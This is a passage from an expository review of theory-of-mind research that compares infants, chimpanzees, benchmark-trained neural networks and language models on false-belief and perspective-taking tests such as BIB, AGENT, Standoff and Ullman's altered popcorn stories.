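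In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. Then the toys changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand made the same movement to the left, now toward the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

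Researchers can test a network that predicts what will happen next in the same way, using its prediction error in place of looking time. The network passes if its error is larger for the ending that should be surprising. It needs neither language nor rewards for this test.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned several infant experiments into short videos of simple shapes moving around a gridworld, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, which show how an agent behaves, and then a test trial. The tasks ask whether an observer expects that

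- an agent wants a particular object, not a particular place;
- a new agent may have different preferences;
- an agent may take another object if walls enclose its favourite;
- an agent fetches a key only when a barrier makes it necessary;
- an agent that has taken efficient paths will continue to do so.

The agents can see the whole maze, so none of the tasks involves a false belief.

The first task adapts Woodward's experiment to a maze. For example, an agent goes to a blue object in the upper left corner eight times and ignores a red one in the lower right. The objects then switch places for the test trial. In the expected ending, the agent goes to the blue object in the lower right. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the upper left again and reaches the red object. Over many such pairs of endings, a network should score close to 100 per cent if it predicts that the agent will go to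 the same object, close to zero if it predicts that the agent will go to the same place, and about 50 per cent if its predictions don't depend on the agent's past choices.

The networks first train on 28,000 simpler episodes, all with expected endings. In some, the agent crosses the maze to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. During training, the networks never see an agent cross the maze to one of two objects, so they have to combine what they have learned.

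Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. The first predicted the agent's next move from familiarisation frames, which it processed without regard to order. It scored 26.3 per cent on the object-or-place task, which means that it had mostly learned the agent's preferred place rather than its preferred object. The second processed the frames in order and scored 48.3 per cent. The third predicted the next video frame and scored 47.6 per cent. In about 70 per cent of trials, the second and third networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had preferred before.

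### Infants and networks on the same displays

The benchmark's correct answers came from earlier experiments that used other displays. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023) therefore showed the benchmark's videos to 58 infants aged 11 months over Zoom, with 47 to 49 in each task. Caretakers kept their eyes closed to avoid influencing the infants.

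| Task | Infants | The three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object or place | surprised when the agent chose the other object (p = 0.049) | one expected the place, two expected neither |
| New agent | no significant difference (p = 0.071), but looked longer at the expected ending | no difference |
| Enclosed object | no difference (p = 0.891) | the video network seemed to pass |
| Efficient agent | surprised by an inefficient path (p = 0.008) | surprised, more strongly than infants |
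| Inefficient agent | no significant difference (p = 0.119) | did not expect the agent to become efficient |
| Unneeded key | no difference (p = 0.853) | surprised, but only when there was no barrier at all |

The infants clearly passed only two of the six tasks. Infants had also passed these two in a smaller experiment with 26 participants, which makes the result more credible than a p-value of 0.049 would on its own. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have failed other tasks because, for example, the key was unfamiliar, whereas infants in earlier studies had understood tools they already knew or had handled. In the new-agent task, the new shape appeared only in the expected ending, so it may have attracted attention.

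They also conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in new surroundings. Their evidence is that the infants' responses to the two kinds of agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.484). But the infants showed no significant surprise at the inefficient agent, so they may have had a weak expectation or none.

To compare the overall patterns, the researchers standardised the infants' looking times and the networks' errors and calculated the typical distance between them, where zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for the network that processed frames in order, and 0.492 for the one that did not. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised was closer to the infants than all three networks, at 0.143. The infants reacted weakly in most tasks, so even an observer that gave every answer the benchmark counts as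 correct could be far from them. The difference on the object-or-place task is therefore better evidence than these distances that the networks lacked something the infants had.

### AGENT and unfamiliar situations

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, also drew on infant research, but used three-dimensional animations with walls, ramps, bridges and gaps. Their benchmark has four kinds of scenario:

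- **Goal preferences:** the agent should pursue the object it chose before, even if the object has moved.
- **Action efficiency:** the agent should stop jumping once the wall is gone.
- **Unobserved constraints:** when the agent jumps behind a screen, the screen should fall to reveal an obstacle that made the jump necessary.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs:** an agent that crosses a wide gap for one object but only a narrow gap for another should choose the first when both are available.

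For comparison, 300 adults rated how surprising the videos were. Their average ratings put every pair in the right order, and individual adults were right about 91 per cent of the time.

Shu and colleagues compared two systems. ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet that receives a list of the objects in a scene and their positions. BIPaCK uses inverse planning. It simulates the agent's path in a physics engine under different rewards and costs, and assigns a high surprise score when the real path is far from the simulated ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system ordered correctly.

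| Test situations | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 90 | 96 |
| A type of trial missing from training | 65 | 94 |
| A whole scenario missing from training | 71 | 94 |

ToMnet-G appears to do as well as people in familiar situations, but even there its scores on the goal-preference trials suggest a shortcut. It scored 100 per cent on trials in which the object the agent liked less was also harder to reach, and 57 and 67 per cent on the other two types. In the first type, it could ignore the agent's preferences and predict that the agent would avoid the difficult obstacle.

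When the training and test videos come from the same source, such a rule will usually work in both, so a network without the ability is likely to pass. An unfamiliar situation can expose the rule by breaking its connection to the right answer. For example, one type of trial contrasts a normal path with one that goes straight through a solid wall. When this type was missing from its training, ToMnet-G ordered only 5 per cent of the pairs correctly, as one would expect if it favoured straight lines. Gandhi and colleagues make a related criticism of the original ToMnet study, which drew its training and test episodes from the same distribution.

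ToMnet-G may have failed in new situations because it lacked knowledge of walls and gaps rather than of agents, and Shu and colleagues expect networks to need training from outside the benchmark. BIPaCK's designers built in the physics, the planning and the assumption that agents want objects, and in the main tests they gave it the true position of everything in the scene. A scenario left out of training was therefore much less new to BIPaCK than to ToMnet-G. BIPaCK's score shows that these assumptions are enough for the task, but not how a network could learn them.

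### What later systems achieved

The best results on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark also come from inverse planning. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) built a model that starts with no strong assumptions about which object each agent prefers or how efficient the agent is, and updates its estimates of both after every trial. It scored between 94.9 and 99.7 per cent on every part of the benchmark.

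Three papers describe networks that learn from examples. Hein and Diepold (2022) reported in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* that a video transformer matched infants more closely than the earlier networks but exploited peculiarities of the training data. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) introduced IRENE in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. IRENE receives the position, colour and shape of everything in the maze. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the video images alone.

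| Score on the benchmark (%) | Hein and Diepold | IRENE | Li and colleagues | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or place | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 | 99.7 |
| New agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 99.2 |
| Inefficient agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 96.6 |
| Key needed to remove a barrier | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 | 99.7 |

The figures for Hein and Diepold's network come from Bortoletto and colleagues; Li and colleagues report 82.1 per cent for it on the last task. None of the three learned networks does well on all four tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues leave the Bayesian model out of their comparison because its designers tuned its measure of surprise on artificial data similar to the test.

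IRENE's scores are also hard to interpret as evidence that it understands agents. It performed at chance when predicting which object an agent would choose, yet it seemed to account for the possibility that a new agent might choose differently. It may have learned preferences only when the objects' locations varied during familiarisation, as they do in the new-agent task, or the new agent's shape may have changed its prediction error for some unrelated reason. A restricted version of IRENE, which received only the relations between neighbouring things, scored 98.2 per cent on the new-agent task but 31.7 per cent on a basic test of efficient movement.

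A high score on this benchmark does not necessarily mean that a network is more like an infant. The Bayesian model scored 99.2 per cent on the new-agent task, where the infants tended to look longer at the ending labelled "expected".

Li and colleagues also added eight tasks, including a wordless Sally-Anne test. An agent repeatedly fetches an object from the same one of two rooms. Then a second agent moves the object to the other room, either in front of the first agent or while it is away. Their transformer scored 97.5 per cent when the first agent had watched the move and 2.4 per cent when it had not. The transformer nearly always predicted that the agent would go where the object was, like the younger children who say that Sally will look in the box. Li and colleagues point out that the transformer may not have learned that the grey walls block the agent's view. In that case, its low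 score would not show that it is unable to track false beliefs.

AGENT has been used much less. Bortoletto and colleagues tried to test IRENE on it but could not reproduce the original systems, whose code was unavailable. In 2024 they knew of no other paper that had used AGENT. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) still says that AI models often treat places rather than objects as an agent's goal. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts developmental experiments for small language models trained on the kind of language that young children hear.

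### Do infants understand false beliefs?

*BabyReasoningBench* uses a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon as one of its human baselines. They reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy somewhere other than where she falsely believed it was. If infants understand false beliefs, three-year-olds may fail the Sally-Anne test because of its other demands, such as language. Kaltefleiter (2022) describes the view that theory of mind is present from infancy as one of several competing accounts.

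Later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce the evidence that 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants' looking times suggested they had no clear prediction. They did replicate a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to what others do not know, which is less demanding than attributing a specific false belief to them.

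Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test. The earlier findings did not replicate for anticipatory looking, which measures where a child looks before someone acts, or for a task in which the child interacts with an adult. Looking time and pupil dilation gave some evidence of sensitivity to beliefs, but this evidence depended on which ending the child saw first. The children's results did not correlate systematically across tasks, though they should if all the tasks measured one ability.

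Some evidence still supports the opposite view. In Woo's (2022) *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, toddlers saw two agents open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. If the agents had not seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the agent who opened the box where the toy used to be, although that box was now empty. The toddlers seem to have judged the agents by their intentions.

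*Do infants understand false beliefs?* argues that the question is still open and that researchers should settle it together. The ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same infant study, has brought supporters of opposing views together to design one. They planned to test about 520 toddlers and 408 adults on anticipatory looking. The first step is to test whether participants distinguish knowledge from ignorance, so even a clear success would leave false beliefs for a later study. The adults are an important control because some laboratories have failed to find belief-based anticipation in adults, who certainly understand false beliefs, which suggests a problem with the measure. Kano and colleagues used the same measure in their study of apes.

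In a false-belief test, an agent that did not see the object move should search in the old place, whether or not infants expect this, and Li and colleagues' transformer got this wrong. But the dispute about infants undermines the claim that the transformer lacks something every infant has. It also weakens any argument that an ability must be simple or built in because it appears at 15 months. Four-year-olds, or people who take the same test as the network, provide a more reliable human baseline for false belief.

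The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' helping and hindering tasks, on which the transformer scored about 60 per cent. These tasks are based partly on the finding about helpful puppets, which the large replication did not confirm.

### Does prediction error measure surprise?

Looking time is an indirect measure even in infants. Heyes's *False belief in infancy* reviews more than 20 experiments and argues that infants may look longer because an ending differs in its colours, shapes or movements from what they saw before. The object-or-place task partly controls for this, since the agent's path is more familiar in the ending that should surprise infants. But an infant might have learned to associate the agent with the blue object without thinking the agent wants it.

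Prediction error can be larger for a likely outcome than for an unlikely one. The networks that predict an agent's movements learn to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. Suppose an agent moves one square left with probability 0.4, stays where it is with probability 0.3, and moves one square right with probability 0.3. The best prediction by this standard is the average position, 0.1 squares to the left. The error is then 0.81 if the agent moves left, 0.01 if it stays and 1.21 if it moves right. Moving left is the most likely outcome, yet it produces 81 times the error of staying. A measure based on the probability of each outcome, such as −log p, would rank them correctly.

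The choice of measure also affects the scores. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error in each video because the average error consistently gave lower scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined three measures: how much the model's estimate of the agent's goal changed, how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changed, and how poorly it could explain the movement. A network and an infant could therefore have the same expectation but differ in measured surprise.

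These problems matter more when researchers compare the size of the surprise, as in the calculation that favoured an observer with no expectations, than when they ask only which of two closely matched endings is more surprising. With a network, researchers can also inspect the prediction itself. In one hindering video, Li and colleagues' transformer correctly predicted which agent the main character would approach, but drew the character arriving at the wrong corner.

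## Agents that must act on what others have seen

ToMnet and the networks that watched the infant videos only had to predict what someone else would do. Other networks control an agent in the scene, and their reward depends on what a competitor can see or has seen. The tests for these agents come from research on chimpanzees.

### The competitive feeding test

By the late 1990s, chimpanzees had done badly on several tests of whether they understand what others see. In one, they begged for food from a person with a bucket over his head as readily as from a person without one. The primatologist Brian Hare and his colleagues suspected that these tests were unnatural, because chimpanzees normally compete for food and may not expect anyone to help them get it.

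Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, had chimpanzees compete for food with conspecifics (members of their own species). A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee wait on opposite sides of a middle room. Each can look under its partly raised door while a person puts down two pieces of food. Then the doors open. The dominant takes nearly all the food it can see and reach, so the subordinate does best by going for a piece the dominant cannot see, such as one on the subordinate's side of a small barrier. Subordinates went for such food much more often than for food both animals could see.

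A subordinate could also succeed by watching where the dominant was heading and going elsewhere. To prevent this, the researchers gave the subordinate a head start, so it had to choose before the dominant entered. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found the same preference in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, but only in some room layouts. They suggest that the layout affects how intense the competition is.

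These experiments varied whether the dominant could see the food at that moment. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) tested whether subordinates also take account of what the dominant saw earlier. The experimenters always hid a piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. In some conditions the dominant did not see them hide it, and in others it saw them hide it but did not see them move it later to the other barrier. In the control conditions the dominant saw the hiding and any move.

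Subordinates got more food when the dominant had missed the hiding or the move. But the amount they got also depends on the dominant, which can go straight to food it has seen someone hide, so whether the subordinate approached at all is a better measure of what it expected. Subordinates held back more often when the dominant had seen the hiding than when it had not (P < 0.01). For food that had moved, the difference was not significant (P = 0.109), although six of seven animals showed it. The moved-food case resembles Sally's, but a subordinate could pass it without attributing a false belief, just by realising that the dominant does not know where the food is now.

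In another experiment, the researchers replaced a dominant that had seen the hiding with one that had not, and subordinates adjusted to the change. When subordinates had to choose between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen, they chose inconsistently. Hare and colleagues attribute this failure to the changed nature of the competition.

### A reinforcement-learning version

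Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a gridworld version with a subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food. Only the subordinate learns. It gains 1,000 points for eating the food when the dominant cannot see it, loses 1,000 for eating it when the dominant can, and loses 0.1 at every time step. An episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so it loses at most 10 points by leaving the food alone.

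Each agent sees the half of the grid in front of it. The subordinate's network receives maps of the things in its view, a map of the squares it can see, and the direction the dominant is facing. The network also has a memory, because the subordinate may turn away from the dominant on its way to the food. The agents trained for 20 million steps on a task with more than 20,000 possible starting arrangements.

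The researchers compared two ways of representing the scene. In an egocentric view, positions are relative to the agent, so the scene turns when the agent does. An allocentric view is a fixed map, like the picture from an overhead camera. The agent's actions can also be egocentric ("forward") or allocentric ("north"). A fixed map might make it easier to take another agent's viewpoint, because it directly shows how the other agent and the food are positioned.

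When trained on labelled examples only to classify whether the dominant could see the food, a network with the fixed map was more than 90 per cent accurate after four passes through the data. A network with the egocentric view had reached only about 83 per cent after twenty.

When agents had to learn the whole task from rewards, only those with both egocentric vision and egocentric actions did well. They ate the food 93.4 per cent of the time when it was safe and avoided it 99.3 per cent of the time when it was not. Agents with the worst of the other three combinations ate safe food only about a third of the time. Labash and colleagues explain that an agent with egocentric vision and actions can simply move forward when food is in front of it. An agent that sees egocentrically but has to choose between north and south also needs to know which way it is facing, which its input does not directly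 show.

The researchers then tried to read from the agents' internal activity whether the dominant could see the food. This worked for three of the four combinations, but only one combination did the task well, so at least two kinds of agent had the information and failed to turn it into the right moves. Navigation was therefore an auxiliary demand that hid part of what they had learned.

What the successful agents learned is quite simple. If p is the dominant's position, f is the position of the food, and d is an arrow in the direction the dominant is facing, the dominant sees the food when

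(f − p) · d > 0,

which means that the food is ahead of it. The program calculates whether the dominant sees the food and sets the reward accordingly, so it directly teaches the agent this distinction. The task also concerns only what the dominant sees now, and there are no obstacles to block its view.

Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is knowing what someone else sees, from level 2, which is knowing how it looks to them. Labash and colleagues claim only a new "level 0" for their agents. They use the term for level 1 behaviour after extensive training on the same task, whereas Hare's chimpanzees had no such training.

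### Standoff

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) varies what an opponent has seen and tests networks on situations missing from their training. A player and an opponent face each other across five boxes. A large treat and a small treat go into two of the boxes and may then move. The player sees everything, but an opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. Both then choose a box in private. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it wins if both choose the same one.

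| What the opponent saw | Where the opponent goes | Player's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both treats going into their boxes | large treat | small treat |
| Only the small treat going into its box | small treat | large treat |
| Both treats, but not the large one's later move to an empty box | the large treat's old box | large treat |
| Only the small treat, but not a later exchange of the two treats | the box that now holds the large treat | small treat |

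In the last row, the opponent has never seen the large treat but will find it by accident, because it goes to where it thinks the small treat is. A player that always takes the large treat when the opponent doesn't know about it will therefore lose here.

The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. In this study, Michelson and colleagues trained a network with a memory on the correct choices instead of using reinforcement learning. When its training included all nine combinations, the network scored at least 97 per cent, but it could have done so by learning separate rules for separate situations.

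The more informative networks were trained on tasks without an opponent and on tasks with an opponent in just one of the nine states. They did almost perfectly in new states where the same treat was usually the right choice, and badly in the others. Training with a fully informed opponent, which resembles the preparation animals would receive, did not transfer to opponents that were ignorant or mistaken. The researchers conclude that the network tends to learn shallow patterns.

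However, a network trained only against fully informed opponents has had no chance to learn that a blocked view changes what an opponent does. Chimpanzees have spent their lives among others who sometimes miss things, so their success after similar preparation would not be a fair standard for this network.

### Mind-reading or behaviour-reading

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that even success on every version of the feeding test would not show that a subject attributes knowledge. They accept that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour and use them to make predictions. A chimpanzee that recognises a threat display expects an attack. Similarly, it could learn to stay away from food that was hidden while a dominant was present and facing it. A chimpanzee that also concluded that the dominant *knows* where the food is would have to notice the same facts, and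 would make the same prediction.

The argument can be put in symbols. Let c be everything a subject can observe about another animal, such as where it was facing when the food moved. A mind-reader infers a belief b = f(c) and then predicts an action a = g(b). But then

a = g(f(c)),

which is itself a rule that leads from observations to actions. A behaviour-reader with this rule will make the same prediction as the mind-reader in every case.

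More controls do not help if they only vary what the other animal did. Povinelli and Vonk write that "control will chase control with no end in sight". For example, when Hare and colleagues replaced one dominant with another, the subordinate could have reasoned that the first had been there and the second had not.

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that such explanations seem ad hoc, because there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rules. This is a good reply for chimpanzees, but it doesn't apply to Labash and colleagues' agents, whose training consisted of exactly those experiences. Researchers can, however, choose what to leave out of a network's training.

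The equation shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that a subject could learn it from the examples it has seen. A network that learns a separate rule for each sequence of events will fail on new sequences, whereas one that represents where the opponent thinks the treats are can use that representation for all of them. Performance on untrained combinations is therefore relevant to the dispute, and the *Standoff* network's poor transfer is evidence that it lacked this general representation.

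Even a network that transfers well might only be reading behaviour. One short rule predicts the opponent's choice in nearly all of *Standoff*: it goes to the place where it last faced the large treat, or the small one if it never faced the large one. This rule is almost the same as the program that controls the opponent. Someone who defines belief by what it does might say that a network following the rule has a simple concept of belief. Povinelli and Vonk would disagree, because the rule depends only on where the opponent was facing.

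### The goggles test

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed an experiment in which past behaviour gives no clue to the answer:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. One pair is opaque and the other is see-through.
2. In separate training, one trainer leaves the room while someone hides food and another stays. Both then point to a container, and the chimpanzee learns to follow the one who stayed.
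3. In the test, both trainers stay but wear different goggles while someone hides the food. The rewards do not favour either choice, so the chimpanzee cannot learn the answer during the test.

The chimpanzee has never seen anyone else in these goggles, so it cannot have learned how people with red or blue rims behave. If it follows the trainer in the see-through pair, it must be using what it saw when it wore them itself. Povinelli and Vonk, who adopted the idea with red and blue buckets, require that the cue be arbitrary and that the subject have no experience of how others behave with it.

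Infants have passed a version of this test. In 2008, Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let 18-month-olds try on blindfolds, some of which were secretly see-through. Infants who had worn the see-through kind were more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult.

Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried something similar with 25 chimpanzees and face masks. The chimpanzees looked where the masked person was facing in about 60 per cent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Chimpanzees may follow gazes too automatically for this behaviour to reveal what they think someone sees.

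The researchers then tested 18 chimpanzees in a competition for food. A person sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reach for it. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid made of fine screen. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees when closed, but the person could see through the screen. The chimpanzees had been able to see through it too while the lids were raised. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, slightly but significantly more than chance (P = 0.036), and did not improve during the test. When the person left the room, they showed no preference. But this control used a transparent lid instead of the screen, so it does not rule out that the chimpanzees avoided the screen for some other reason.

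The eye-tracking study *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) was also a goggles test. Apes watched an actor go behind a barrier. Each ape had experienced only one kind of barrier, either opaque or see-through at close range. The researchers measured how much longer an ape looked at the box where the actor had last seen the object than at the other box. This score differed between the groups (P = 0.033), but it came from only 30 of the 47 apes. The groups' first looks did not differ significantly (P = 0.46). In the group that had experienced the opaque barrier, seven apes looked first at the box where a mistaken actor should search, and six looked first at the other.

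These results favour the view that apes can apply their own visual experience to others, though the effects are small. Karg and colleagues note that a chimpanzee might instead learn that a screen does not block a line of sight, and then imagine a line from the person's eyes to the food. It would still be applying something it learned through its own eyes to another individual, which goes beyond remembering how others behave, but it might not think of the person as having a visual experience.

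### A goggles test for trained agents

In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues left the goggles test out of their gridworld because the test requires learning from very few examples. Meta-learned agents are suited to it because they can learn within an episode.

An equivalent test could use two screens of different colours, one opaque and one see-through, where the agent can see which is which only from close up. The program would randomly choose which colour is opaque in each episode, and the agent would first approach both screens to find out. After watching a large treat go into a box, a competitor would walk behind one of the screens, and the treat would then be moved to another box. If that screen is opaque, the competitor should go to the old box and the agent can take the large treat. If it is see-through,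 the agent should settle for a small treat elsewhere.

Training has to keep the coloured screens separate from the competitors. Some episodes could have screens but no competitor, and others a competitor but only ordinary walls. If screens and competitors appeared together, the agent could learn from its rewards how competitors behave behind a screen that blocked its own view, and the test would no longer distinguish the two explanations. As a control, agents that have not looked through the screens should do no better than chance at telling which competitor is misinformed.

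Success would mean the agent had applied its own experience of a screen to someone else. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might never have learned that screens and walls have anything in common.

The closest existing experiment is by Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. They wrote a program that plays *Standoff* perfectly using two matching chains of modules. One chain computes what the player sees, believes and should choose, and the other does the same for the opponent. They then replaced individual modules with small neural networks, which learned only from whether the final choice was right.

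These networks were trained on tasks with no opponent, with fully informed opponents and, in one version, also with opponents that had not seen a treat. This last group addresses the objection that a network cannot learn how ignorant opponents behave without examples of them. When a network had to learn when the opponent's view was blocked, the program was right on only 40 to 52 per cent of the hardest tests, which included all those with false beliefs. The network for the opponent's beliefs generalised well once its training included ignorant opponents, so the main difficulty was working out what the opponent could see. But the network for the player's own beliefs also reached only 88 per cent, so some of the difficulty was unrelated to modelling the opponent.

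Michelson and colleagues then made the player and opponent modules share their weights. In one version, the shared weights learned only from the player's own experience, which is the idea behind the goggles test. This did not consistently improve performance on new tasks, possibly because the player always sees everything and so has no experience of missing an event. Hiding random moments from the player during training did not consistently help either.

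This was not a full goggles test, because the networks did not have to find out by looking whether a particular barrier was see-through. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes letting the player swap roles with the opponent, which would give the player direct experience of a blocked view. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) also explores how a network could learn to estimate mental states by observing itself.

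### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

The opponents in *Standoff* all follow the same program, but people and other agents vary in their strategies. An agent that trains with many kinds of partner can learn to identify which kind it has met within an episode, just as the meta-learned agents worked out which slot machine was better.

Suppose an agent shares a kitchen with a partner who is equally likely to be a cook or a dishwasher. A cook fetches an onion on 90 per cent of turns and a dishwasher on 30 per cent. If the partner fetches an onion on each of its first two turns, the probability that it is a cook rises to 90 per cent. The calculation is of the same kind as for ToMnet's two species of random agent. The agent can then take over the dishes. The agent has inferred its partner's strategy and adapted to it, but has considered only how often the partner fetches onions.

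The network in the Overcooked study, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, uses a somewhat richer description of the partner, a set of labelled intentions. "Zero-shot coordination" means cooperating with a partner one has not trained with. The designers wrote the list of intentions in advance, so the network did not have to discover that partners have intentions. It can also learn to recognise these intentions from the movements that usually come before each action.

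An agent may not need a separate network to model others. Ostrow (2022), in *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, looked for theory of mind in a recurrent network trained only to play a competitive game through reinforcement learning. As the title indicates, the network represented its opponent's strategy and used this to adapt. Representing a strategy may only mean representing a pattern of behaviour, not what the opponent has seen.

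*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) compares agents with and without an explicit model of the opponent in a world where fog hides everything beyond the agent's surroundings. The model estimates which target the opponent is heading for, even when the opponent is out of sight. The agents trained against one greedy opponent and then faced two unfamiliar ones, so the study tests transfer rather than training with varied partners. According to the paper's title, spatial inference makes learning more stable, but each version had only three training runs. The agent can infer where its opponent is going without considering whether the opponent is mistaken about anything.

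As described, these tasks require only adaptation to behaviour. A more demanding test would use partners with different knowledge. Suppose two partners follow the same strategy and have always fetched onions from the left cupboard, but the onions are then moved to the right cupboard while only the first partner is watching. An agent that relies on the partners' habits will predict that both go left, while one that accounts for what they have seen will predict that the first goes right. An agent could also make the second prediction by using a line-of-sight rule. Placing the second partner behind one of the coloured screens could distinguish such a rule from an inference based on the agent's own experience.

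## Written theory-of-mind tests for language models

Much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models has been about written stories like Sally's. The best-known results are from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same kinds of story and argument with newer models.

### From a puppet show to a text

Children usually watch the Sally-Anne test acted out with dolls. They can see the basket, the box and the room, and they decide what to pay attention to. A written story contains only the details the writer included, and readers normally assume that the writer had a reason for including each one.

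Hu and colleagues give the example of a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Suppose the writer adds that Sam, who has just found the bag, cannot smell or taste its contents. Someone watching the scene would take this for granted, but mentioning it in a text suggests that Sam has to rely on the label, although she can see the popcorn.

A single word can have a similar effect. In another story, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as video. A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should expect audio. But the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect a confused character. Hu and colleagues suspect that people who know they are taking a test are better than language models at disregarding such hints.

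Language models also learn from texts that leave out the obvious. Few people would write that someone looked at a bag of popcorn and believed it was popcorn. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) suggest that models may therefore favour surprising continuations, such as a character who makes a mistake. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as important.

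The written test may also be easier for a model in one respect. A child who has seen the chocolate move has to set aside her own knowledge to answer from Sally's point of view. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, argue that a model may have no perspective of its own to set aside, so the story may not test it the way it tests a child.

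### The bag of popcorn

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. Some of the stories were versions of the Sally-Anne test, and others used the unexpected-contents task, in which a container's contents don't match its appearance.

In one of these, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with the label "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, but she reads the label. Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete sentences about the story and measured the probability it gave to each word. The model correctly gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent as what Sam would see if she opened the bag, and "chocolate" 99 per cent as what she believed was inside.

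Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should not believe that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95 per cent probability to "chocolate" when completing a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. Ullman made three other changes to this story and four to another in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away.

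| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the original answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
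| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Some of these tests are better than others. If Sam cannot read, she has no reason to believe that the bag contains either food, yet the model has to complete the sentence. In the last story, Ullman wrote that John and Mark don't know what happened in the room while they were away. A reader could take this to mean that Mark doesn't know about the cat, although he moved it himself.

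GPT-3.5's answers also depended on how Ullman worded and spaced the prompt. After the story with the transparent bag, he had the model complete a sentence about Sam's delight at finding the bag and what she loves eating. The model gave popcorn a probability of 58 per cent and chocolate 36 per cent, which is inconsistent with the 95 per cent it gave chocolate when completing a sentence about her belief. When the story contained an accidental double space, chocolate became the more likely answer to the question about what she loves eating. A model that had worked out what Sam believes should have answered consistently, regardless of spacing.

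Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it has 99 per cent mastered multiplication. This is a good argument when the failed problem requires only the ability in question. But the transparent bag requires several things, and a model might fail for any of these reasons:

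- It may not connect the word "transparent" with being able to see through the bag.
- It may not infer that Sam looks at the contents when she reads the label.
- It may infer that she sees the popcorn but not that she therefore knows what is in the bag.
- It may match the story to others about misleading labels and give the usual answer.
- It may treat the label as important because the writer mentioned it.
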